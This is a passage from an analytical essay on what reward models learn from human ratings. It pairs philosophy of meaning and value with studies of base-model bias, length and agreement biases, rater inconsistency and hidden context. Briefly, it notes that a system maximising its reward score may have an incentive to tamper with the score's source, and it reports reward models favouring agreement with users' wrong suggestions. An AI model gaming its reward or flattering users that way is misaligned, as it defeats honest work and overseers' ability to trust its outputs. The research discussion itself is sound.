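| Reward model built from Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
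| Llama-3 8B chatbot, before and after training on its reward model | 69.0%, then 71.2% | 51.3%, then 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B chatbot, before and after training on its reward model | 39.1%, then 43.9% | 42.3%, then 48.2% |

The reward models ranked the principles much as the raters did, but training chatbots on those reward models brought the chatbots' rankings closer to the raters' only by amounts within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that such training may not pass the raters' discretion on to a chatbot. However, they tested the chatbots on comparing replies, whereas training had taught them to write replies. A chatbot might follow the raters' priorities when writing and still judge other people's replies poorly.

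More principles would not remove the raters' discretion. Adding principles would leave fewer pairs of responses on which no principle favors either one, but would probably make conflicts between principles more common. Narrowing the principles to avoid conflict would leave more pairs that none of them settles. Legal philosophers disagree about what a judge does in such cases. H. L. A. Hart thought that a judge has to make new law when the existing rules don't settle a case, while Dworkin thought that there was normally still a right answer to find. The measures can't show which view is right, because a rater who discovers the right balance between two principles would leave the same record as one who simply picks a principle.

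### When neither reply is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no right answer to discover. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she imagines tasting a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and judging that neither tastes better. If they were equally good, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it better than the sorbet, but she may judge that it doesn't. So neither is better, and they aren't equally good. Chang says that the two are on a par, meaning that they are similar in overall value but too different in kind to be equal.

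She does not discuss reward models there, but a reward model that gives each reply a single score cannot represent this pattern. Raters might split evenly between a warm reply and a brisk one, and between the brisk reply and a slightly clearer version of the warm one, yet prefer the clearer warm reply to the original by 73 to 27. If the company trains the model on equal numbers of these comparisons, the best-fitting scores put the clearer warm reply 0.31 points above the brisk one, and the original 0.31 points below it. The model therefore ranks all three replies, predicting a 58 per cent preference in the two comparisons where the raters had none.

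The company could avoid this by keeping two scores for each reply and calling one reply better only if it wins on both. If the warm reply scores (3, 1), its clearer version (3.5, 1.5) and the brisk reply (1, 3), the clearer version beats the original warm reply, but neither warm reply beats the brisk one. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) likewise suggest that rankings by algorithms may need to allow parity as a result. A "tie" button would not be enough, because it would record the replies as equal.

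An even split doesn't prove parity, since half the raters may firmly prefer each reply, or all of them may be unsure. Chang argues that uncertainty doesn't explain her dessert example, because people have authority over what tastes good to them, so someone who has tried both desserts isn't missing any information. A rater doesn't have that authority over which reply will please a customer, so ignorance is a better explanation of ratings than of the dessert example. Chang adds that in some other cases people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better.

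Other philosophers, including John Broome and J. R. G. Williams, explain hard choices by indeterminacy, meaning that there is no fact about which option is better. Chang objects that it would then always be rational to settle a hard choice arbitrarily. She says in *Human in the Loop!* that how the options compare in a hard choice never justifies flipping a coin. Her objection is persuasive for choosing a career but less so for choosing between two polite replies, though she intends her account to cover small choices too, such as how to wear one's hair.

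Chang thinks a person facing a hard choice can commit to an option. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy gives herself a new reason to become a philosopher instead of a lawyer. She can also drift, for example by going to law school because it is easiest, which Chang thinks is also rational. What people do in such cases shapes their later values, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

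When a company makes raters choose between replies that are on a par, the rating may therefore record a commitment that did not exist before. A rater who chooses in a few seconds has more likely drifted into a choice without committing to it. Even a real commitment would give a reason only to the rater who made it, and she could abandon it a moment later. If anyone needs to commit to a warm style, it is the company, which could do so openly and tell its raters. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) similarly uses Chang's work to describe dilemmas in designing, training and deploying AI systems, and proposes commitments as a response.

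Chang told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that forcing a ranking on such options distorts values, and that AI systems should recognise hard choices and present them to people. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify such choices, and that handing decisions to people is not enough in many settings. A support chatbot that answers thousands of customers a day could not practically ask the company about each greeting.

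### A practice of correction

Kripke's response to his sceptic, which he calls the sceptical solution, suggests another way to do without hidden facts. He concedes that no fact about the bookkeeper, considered alone, makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. But people still find it useful to say that she means addition. They say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her, or eventually stop saying it, if she gives answers like 5. Once they accept that she can add, they rely on her for sums nobody has checked.

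Kripke is describing when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. He is not claiming that 125 is the correct answer because most people would give it. That would be a theory about a community's dispositions, and his objections to theories about one person's dispositions would apply to it too.

The idea comes from Wittgenstein, who discussed it in lectures at Cambridge in 1939. He imagined training someone to apply a formula to numbers below 100, without minding what that person did from 100 onwards. He thought people continue a series in the same way largely because they have had similar training and live in similar ways. A company that took this seriously would pay as much attention to its raters' training and shared background as to the wording of its guidelines, because more precise wording always leaves some room for raters to apply it differently.

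For ratings, this approach has an advantage over matching the raters' choices, because a practice includes both the choices and ways of checking them. Even if all the raters choose the reply with the wrong deadline, one of them can open the returns policy and object, and the others will accept that the policy settles it.

But the approach needs people to do the correcting. While InstructGPT's raters were working, they could take difficult cases to the researchers in a shared chat room. Once the ratings are finished, the reward model goes on scoring replies that none of the raters will read, and it is unclear whether the model belongs to the community whose practice it is supposed to continue.

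A reward model can come close to passing a test of agreement with human raters. InstructGPT's reward models matched the choices of raters left out of training almost as often as the raters matched one another. But a person who passes such a test can still be corrected and can correct others, whereas a reward model gives the same score to the same reply, however many people object, until a developer retrains it. Buyl and colleagues describe a related contrast with courts, where precedents develop slowly, case by case, and other judges can review them. A model can repeat a rater's choice across millions of conversations at once.

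The company's staff could correct the scores instead by reading a sample of them, or customers could do so by complaining about replies. But staff may accept a vague answer about refunds that customers would reject, so the company would again have to decide whose corrections count. If nobody checks the scores on some topic, on this view nothing makes them right or wrong. That is hard to accept when a customer has lost money by relying on a wrong deadline. A defender can say that the ordinary practice of looking up the policy could have corrected the score, even though nobody looked. That reply works less well for tone, because there is no policy to look up.

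### Whether the question is idle

An engineer might conclude that none of this affects her work. To her, a reward function is whatever code fills a certain place in the training algorithm. She wants to know what kind of system training will produce, and how people interpret the code makes no difference to that. Unlike someone who holds the network-only view, she needn't agree that the scores are the model's values, because she can do without the word "values".

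Her objection seems especially strong against the question of whether a reward is constitutive or evidential. A reward is constitutive if it is itself what the system in training is meant to maximise, and evidential if it is only a sign of what the system is meant to maximise, as a thermometer reading is a sign of the temperature. Someone could describe the same training run either way without changing any code.

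However, an algorithm can also build the difference in. A developer could write one that treats each score r as a noisy measurement of a reply's real worth θ, so that

r = θ + ε,

where ε is random error. If the algorithm starts by expecting a worth of 0, with a variance of 1, and the error also has a variance of 1, then a score of 4 leads to an estimate of 4 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 2. If the variance of the error is 3, the estimate is only 1. Ordinary chatbot training makes no such correction and treats the score of 4 as the quantity to increase.

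A system that maximises the score itself may have an incentive to tamper with whatever produces it, whereas a system that treats the score as evidence would gain nothing from tampering, because this would only make its measurements worse. Its uncertainty would also give it a reason to avoid actions it could not undo. In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx raises the same problem about people: if reward were just a signal in the brain, the best life would be spent pressing a button to produce it, yet people regard such behaviour as pathological.

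The engineer can welcome this, since the difference lies in what the code does. But she runs into difficulty when she has to say that something has gone wrong. The support company's three ratings fit three networks equally well, with accuracy weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. She can calculate exactly how each network would score any reply and how a chatbot trained on it would behave, but she can't determine from this which network is faulty. The evidential algorithm doesn't help either, because a score contains an error only relative to θ, and somebody has to say what θ is supposed to measure.

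The engineer will probably answer that a network is faulty if it doesn't do what the company wanted. That definition is enough for many purposes, and it lets her talk about errors without claiming that the model values anything. But the company collected ratings because it could not say in advance which reply it wanted in every case. When a customer asks something new, the company's staff must either make a new decision or work out what their earlier wishes and the raters' choices imply, which is the question the engineer hoped to avoid.

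## Whether the same ratings produce the same values in practice

The three networks with accuracy weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 were invented examples that fit the support company's ratings equally well. Real reward models can have billions of weights and learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, so training might lead them all to much the same scores. Researchers can test this by training several models on the same comparisons, changing something else about the training, and checking how the models score replies unlike those in the comparisons.

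### Love and freedom

There are too many possible replies to score them all, but every one-token reply can be scored. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored about 256,000 tokens for each model built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for each one built on Meta's Llama 3, including fragments of words, computer code and emoji.

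One developer trained two of the ten models on the same comparisons, one from a Gemma base and one from a Llama base. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in how differently two models ranked the tokens (R² = .27). Other differences between the models, such as size and training data, accounted for the rest.

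The models also tended to give low scores to the names of some groups, including "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If raters reject abusive replies, and those replies often name these groups, a model can match the ratings about as well by giving low scores to the names as by giving low scores to the abuse.

In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested the difference between base models more systematically. They used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). They put 54 versions of the question to ten leading models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

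When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A model that gave "love" a high score regardless of the question would have ranked it high both times, so the reversal suggests that these differences reflect what the models count as good. The differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so they may have less to do with what the models count as good.

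The differences in agency and communion had a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If two sets of values are bell-shaped and d is 0.4, a random value from the higher set will exceed one from the lower set about 61% of the time. The difference is moderate, but it appears among the top answers, which matter most for training a chatbot. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

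The same difference was present in the base models before anyone trained them on comparisons. To find it, Christian and colleagues compared the probability p that Gemma gives a token with the probability q that Llama gives it, using

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

Suppose Gemma answers "Love" half the time and Llama a tenth of the time. The score for "Love" is the average of the two probabilities times the log of their ratio, 0.3 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.48, which is a strong lean towards Gemma. Because the score is multiplied by the average probability, a token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a trillion under Llama scores almost zero, despite its larger ratio. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

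### Identical comparisons, different base models

The ten public models differ in more than their base model. For instance, three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, settings and loss for both. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback.

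The researchers saved each model every 1,000 training steps and had it rank the agency and communion words. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, as the Gemma model's scores for agency words and the Llama model's scores for communion words rose. Then the rankings settled and the gap remained. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap.

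The reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma model did. Its gap from the Llama model was also more persistent, and did not narrow during the Skywork runs or close with 106,000 comparisons. An outside team's Llama and Gemma models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

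These runs are the best evidence that a realistic number of ratings can fail to determine how a reward model scores new cases. They don't show that unlimited ratings would also fail. More data shrank the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the comparisons were not chosen to teach the models whether to score love above freedom. Far fewer comparisons on that subject might close the gap faster than another 100,000 general ones. The runs were also limited to small models and two kinds of word, and because the researchers fixed the random seed, the runs don't show how much the gap would vary if the training were repeated with different seeds.

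There may still be a fact about what the models should value, despite the gap. Two students who learn from the same worked examples may answer a new problem differently, and one of them may be right.

Base models also influence scores for longer replies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, found that reward models rank text written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remained when the researchers compared only models with the same source of training data. The training data also affected rankings. Models trained on comparisons from the Tulu project ranked Tulu's replies higher than models trained on Skywork's comparisons did.

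### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed how much this can matter. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model using different seeds, making 25 per size.

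On pairs like those they were trained on, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they matched raters' choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For replies from an assistant, the average was 69.2 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 16 new outputs. Two reward models whose base models had different seeds chose different outputs more than half the time, for both tasks and at every size. They still agreed more often than two models choosing at random, which would differ 15 times in 16, and several of the outputs may have been almost equally good. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to expect the disagreement. When the researchers trained a system on one reward model's scores,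 the reward models agreed even less about its outputs.

Averaging the scores of five reward models helped, especially when their base models were pretrained with different seeds, but it could not correct errors that all five shared. Even with averaged scores, systems trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats, and summarisers trained on raters' choices became too wordy. So the same ratings gave different reward models some of the same preferences, including unwanted ones.

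Later work found that reward models differed even when they shared a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze one base model and trained ten separate final layers on the same comparisons. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for the same reply averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a spread of about two points. Some of this spread may be harmless, since comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to every score for a prompt, and the models may differ in that constant. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

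The constant does not affect accuracy, but accuracy can also vary with the seed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained a reward model with five seeds and found that its score on RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011 overall, but by 0.072 on a part of the test that the paper describes as depending on subtle differences in preference.

### Length, confidence and agreement

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models for preferences more ordinary than those for love or freedom, which may seem remote from a support chatbot's work. Three of the models came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but had different base models.

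In one test, the researchers took questions on which each model scored the right option highest, then added a user's suggestion to each question. In another, they attached low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether a model scored the more confident versions higher on the questions it got right.

| Base of the Skywork model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
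|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |

The smallest model did worst on all three measures, which may just reflect its size. The other two are about equally large, and each did better than the other at something. The Qwen model resisted wrong suggestions better, while the Llama model's scores for confidence were a better guide to whether it had the answer right. (The first two columns rest on slightly different questions for each model, because each model could answer different ones.)

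The test for length used school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words and a right answer padded to about 477 words. A model that scored only correctness would rate the right answer above the wrong one equally often at both lengths. An older model, built on DeBERTa, did so much more often when the right answer was padded. Several of the newer models showed the opposite pattern and sometimes scored the wrong answer above the padded right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the well-known preference for long replies, and seem to have overcorrected.

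Fein and colleagues could also remove much of the length preference without retraining. They took the network's internal activity for padded right answers, subtracted its activity for short ones, and scaled the average difference to a direction p of length one. They then replaced the activity h for any reply with

h − (p·h)p.

If h is (3, 4) and p is (0, 1), removing the part of h that lies along p leaves (3, 0), so the final layer can no longer use that part. In the DeBERTa model, this reduced the correlation between score and length on a separate test set from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. A network's scores can therefore depend much less on length while it still picks the preferred reply about as often.

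The same method failed for agreement with users. Changes that made the models less likely to agree with wrong suggestions also made them less likely to agree with right ones, or did other damage. In these models, the signal for agreeing with the user seems to be mixed with signals that help identify good answers.

### Learning the exceptions

A reward model can match a rater's choice because it learned something from other pairs that applies to this one, or because it memorised this pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated these by training the same model on 25 random subsets of two public datasets, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.4 when not, the difference of 0.5 measures how much it had to memorise.

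The model needed little memorising to match raters when they chose the longer or more compliant reply, but much more when they chose a short one, sometimes a single word. After training, it agreed with raters about many of the short replies it had seen, but on unseen pairs it went back to favouring longer ones. This resembles the quus-like score, in a mild form and in a real model, except that the rule the model follows on new pairs is simple and the ratings encouraged it.

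The models also learned incidental features of how the researchers had built the datasets. One dataset, PRISM, contains replies from 21 chatbots. Which chatbot had written each reply was the second-best predictor of what the reward model had memorised, after the strength of the user's preference. People did prefer some chatbots to others, so the chatbot's identity often predicted which reply they preferred.

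In the other dataset, the model did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to how the dataset's creators recruited these people, almost all of them in a second wave. But the creators designed that wave to include more people with less education, so recruitment and education coincide, as accuracy and length did in the support company's ratings. The model may instead have done worse because this group has different preferences. The study also reports associations rather than causes, and its estimates for unseen pairs are rough because each pair had only five held-out runs.

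A reward model may not learn the human preference in every pair it is trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained without Anthropic's 160,800 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness and one trained with them. Training on the pairs raised agreement with the human choice from 57 to 74 per cent, but the model still scored the rejected reply higher in the other 26 per cent. In 8 per cent of all pairs, the version trained without them matched the human choice and the version trained with them did not.

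Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which replies were more helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34 per cent of those that both got wrong. They conclude that the two systems share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters', and that ambiguous pairs cause part of the mismatch. Some ratings may also be mistakes, in which case a model that fitted all of them would be a worse guide to what the raters wanted.

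### Whose opinions the scores match

If the base model and the seed affect the scores, they may also affect whose opinions get higher scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to survey questions. She converted each model's scores into percentages, as if they were the shares of a population choosing each answer, and measured how closely these matched the real answers of different groups, where 1 is a perfect match.

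On questions from PRISM, the best model's match with all respondents was 0.930 and the worst model's was 0.732. These figures varied more by model than by group. But the models tended to match the same groups best. When 60 groups in a set of American opinion surveys were ranked by how well each model matched them, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. The best-matched groups were Southerners and people with less formal education.

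The absolute figures need care because they depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. Suppose 73 per cent of people choose the first of two answers. A model that scores that answer one point higher matches them perfectly. A model that scores it two points higher implies that 88 per cent would choose it, so its match on the measure used for the American surveys drops to 0.85, although both models favour the same answer. The agreement about groups is more informative, but the seven models had different developers and training data, so the study can't show whether the agreement comes from the ratings, the base models or something all seven models have in common.

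### How each view explains the results

These experiments don't refute any of the views outright, because no view implies that two networks trained on the same comparisons must score every new reply alike. The views differ on what a gap between the networks' scores means.

The network-only view gives the simplest explanation, that the Llama and Gemma models have different values. But it also implies that Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models have 25 sets of values, and that a developer who reruns the training with a new seed changes the model's values by accident. A defender of the view can accept this, but then knowing the ratings is not enough to know what a particular model values.

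On the selection-history view, the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" may not be a difference in values. The comparisons probably did little to reward ranking either word above the other, so the gap looks like a leftover from the base model. Including the base model's training in the history doesn't obviously make the gap a difference in values, because that training rewarded predicting the next word, and a likely answer need not be a good one. By contrast, ratings did reinforce the preference for length, so anyone who holds the view has to say whether the ratings selected for length itself or for something that usually came with it.

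Someone who thinks a reward model only needs to match raters' choices will treat the two models as imperfect approximations of those choices. To find out which is closer, the developer can ask the raters whether love or freedom is greater. If they split evenly, the scores should be equal, and both models are wrong. This explanation works less well for the mismatches in *SEAL*, because it counts any departure from a consistent pattern in the ratings as the model's error, even where the raters had misunderstood the replies.

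If an idealised rater determines the correct values, at least one of the two models is wrong where they disagree, unless ideal raters would also disagree with one another or have no preference. The experiments can't show which model, if either, is wrong, but they do show that developers can't find out by training a second model on the same comparisons and checking whether it agrees, since two models can share an error.

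Interpreting the ratings by asking what reasons could support them is most useful for explaining the shortcuts. Nobody has a good reason to score a correct mathematics answer below a wrong one for being wordy, or to mark down the name of a group because abusive people use it. Someone interpreting the ratings this way can call these scores errors even if they fit the ratings. The method helps much less with love and freedom, since there are good reasons to value both, and choices between ordinary chatbot replies hardly bear on which matters more.

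Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is "as much a consideration of values as of performance". But if values require a decision, choosing a base model for other reasons isn't enough. A developer who picked Gemma for its accuracy didn't decide that love matters more than freedom, and neither did one who picked a random seed. Developers could make such a decision deliberately by testing several base models on questions they care about, choosing one for its answers and telling users why.

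## Whether ratings record what raters value

Even if every base model and random seed led to the same scores, those scores could still misrepresent what raters value. A rating can also depend on how a question struck the rater that day, or on what she believed about the system she was rating. Researchers have measured several of these influences, and some have tried to correct for them. The behaviour-matching view can accept corrections that need only more facts about the rater. Reason-based interpretation relies on corrections that also need a view of what good judgement is.

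### The same rater, twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, to check whether raters agree with themselves. PRISM's participants were 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

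In PluriHarms, 36 per cent of 673 such pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports that 20 per cent of 683 pairs were inconsistent and that the average difference was 23.7 points. Both figures can be right only if the inconsistent fifth differed by nearly 60 points on average. That is hard to believe, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave different scores even though the prompt, reply and chatbot were identical. One person scored the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a survey-research term for answers people give when they have no opinion. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues classify another 14 as constructed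 preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

Repeating a question shows only that the scores changed. The researchers distinguish the first two categories by content. Nobody has a plausible basis for a strong preference about a greeting, whereas the same person can reasonably see a neutral reply to a controversial question in two ways. Drawing this distinction requires judging what reasons raters could have, which can't be done from the scores alone.

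A behaviour-matcher can reply that a reward model doesn't need to distinguish between the causes of a rater's choices. If someone chooses reply A over reply B in 75 per cent of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 1.1 points, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. They object that the gap would be the same whether the rater was weighing real considerations or just reacting to the order of the replies. More elaborate noise models could separate these cases if the data recorded the order, but someone would still have to decide to remove the influence of order and keep that of a concern for balance.

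Wording had a large effect too. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning despite different wording, and ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in about one in six comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to surface wording, but the rater may not have realised that the second request, which reads like an engineering task, was dangerous. If so, she lacked information, and her preference about dangerous requests may have been stable.

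### Filtering out inconsistent raters

An obvious remedy is to drop the raters who contradict themselves most. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They write in the abstract that filtering shifted average ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but in the body of the paper they give 13.19 points as the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

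More consistent raters tended to judge prompts more harmful (the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and her average harm score was −0.65), so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not cancel out the difference. But part of the correlation may come from how the researchers measured inconsistency, because a rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 can rarely differ from herself by 15 points. Filtering for consistency would then select severe raters, whether or not their preferences were clearer.

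A company can drop inconsistent raters without judging what is harmful, by counting each rater's contradictions and applying a threshold. But to claim that the remaining ratings are better evidence of what people value, it must also assume that real preferences are stable. That assumption seems right for the greeting but less clear for the reply about Kanye West, where an inconsistent rater might have seen two sides of the question and judged it better than someone who saw only one.

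Consistent raters may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answer every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not detect this difference. The company also could not easily avoid inconsistency by hiring different people, since demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in it. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

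### Beliefs about the system

A perfectly consistent rater may still base her choice on a guess about what the system can do. Suppose a car can take a safe route worth 0, or a risky route on which a correct move later earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. If the rater thinks the car will make the correct move with probability q, she expects the risky route to be worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This is 8 at q = 0.9, so she prefers the risky route, and −2 at q = 0.4, so she prefers the safe one. Two raters who care about exactly the same outcomes will make opposite choices if they disagree this much about the car.

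Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) used a similar example in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* and tested the idea on people. Participants compared pairs of simulated driving videos. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched neither. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

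The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The third group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Each group had only 46 people after quality checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is therefore fair evidence that a vivid video can shift preferences, but weaker evidence about the beliefs raters ordinarily bring with them.

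The support company could easily run into the same problem with text. A rater who thinks the chatbot can issue refunds may prefer a reply that promises one today, while one who thinks it can't will prefer a reply that passes the customer to staff. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on. This corrects raters' factual beliefs, and a behaviour-matcher can welcome it as a way to collect more useful choices.

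It is harder to say what raters should believe. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that lead to the best system after training, and these need not be true. In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. When it moved at random one time in ten, simulated raters who assumed it never did produced a better agent than raters who knew the real rate (an average return of 3.11 against 1.47). When it moved at random three or five times in ten, accurate beliefs worked best, because the optimistic raters taught it to walk beside the cliffs. The researchers could compare these results because they had written the reward function themselves, but a company that uses ratings to find out what is good has no such function to check against.

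### Hidden context

Raters also differ for reasons that are missing from the training data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's background, her instructions or the kind of customer she has in mind. They proved that standard training then combines the differing preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each reply by its average share of wins against the alternatives.

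Suppose the company has raters compare a one-line answer, an answer with steps and a copy of the full returns policy. Sixty percent of the raters picture a regular customer and rank the answers in that order. The other 40 percent picture someone new to the shop and rank the steps first, the policy second and the one-line answer last.

| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average share of wins |
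|---|---|---|
| One line | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Steps | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Full policy | 40% and 0% | 20% |

A majority of raters prefers the single line to each alternative, but a model trained on equal numbers of each comparison scores the steps highest, about 0.3 points above the single line. If the company leaves out the full policy, the single line scores about 0.4 points above the steps. The ranking of these two replies therefore depends on whether the comparisons include a third that hardly any rater wanted. This reversal happens without any rater making a mistake or changing her mind, and it results from a voting rule that nobody chose.

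Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of possible scores for each reply, so that developers could treat a wide range as a sign that hidden context might be affecting the ratings. Researchers have since suggested personal reward models and other ways of representing disagreement, an approach called pluralistic alignment. Ghafouri and colleagues accept these methods where people really disagree, but object that the methods assume each response is a preference. If someone scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 another, they argue, a model personalised to that person has nothing stable to learn.

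*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) uses the type of task to separate useful disagreement from error. If raters count how often a name appears in a document and give two different answers, at least one is wrong. If they label a picture, they may disagree because the picture is ambiguous. If they decide whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll want developers to keep the disagreement. To show that forcing agreement can backfire, they retell the story of researchers who defined television violence so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

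This advice is sensible for questions about one thing at a time, but a choice between two whole replies usually combines several. Even if the company collected separate ratings for each quality, as Coyne recommends, it would still have to decide whether to put regular or new customers first. More facts about the raters would show which customer each had in mind, but whose preference should prevail depends on what the company wants the ratings for.

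### Modelling what the rater believed

If a company knew what a rater thought she was looking at, it could apply her rating to that instead of to what was really there. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. It begins with an experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand. Some thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and rewarded it. Taken at face value, their ratings favour holding the hand in front of the ball, but anyone who knows what these raters believed can infer that they favoured grasping it.

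In the theory, each possible behaviour has features, such as accuracy or fluency, in various strengths, and the rater attaches a fixed worth to each feature. Two sums then use the same worths:

real value = sum of (actual strength × worth)

rater's evaluation = sum of (strength she believes is there × worth).

The shoe ratings put the fluent reply with the wrong deadline one point ahead of the clumsy, correct one. Suppose the company also knows, from pairs of equally fluent replies, that its raters value a unit of accuracy at one point. The value it infers for fluency then depends on the belief model, the assumption about how replies look to the raters.

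| Belief model | Equation from the ratings | Worth of fluency | Real value of the fluent reply minus the clumsy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see accuracy and fluency correctly | fluency − 1 = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each unit of fluency makes a reply look two units more accurate | (2 + fluency) − 1 = 1 | 0 | −1 |

With the second belief model, the same ratings put the replies in the opposite order. A company that trained its chatbot on the corrected values would teach it to give the right deadline, even though the raters mostly chose the wrong one.

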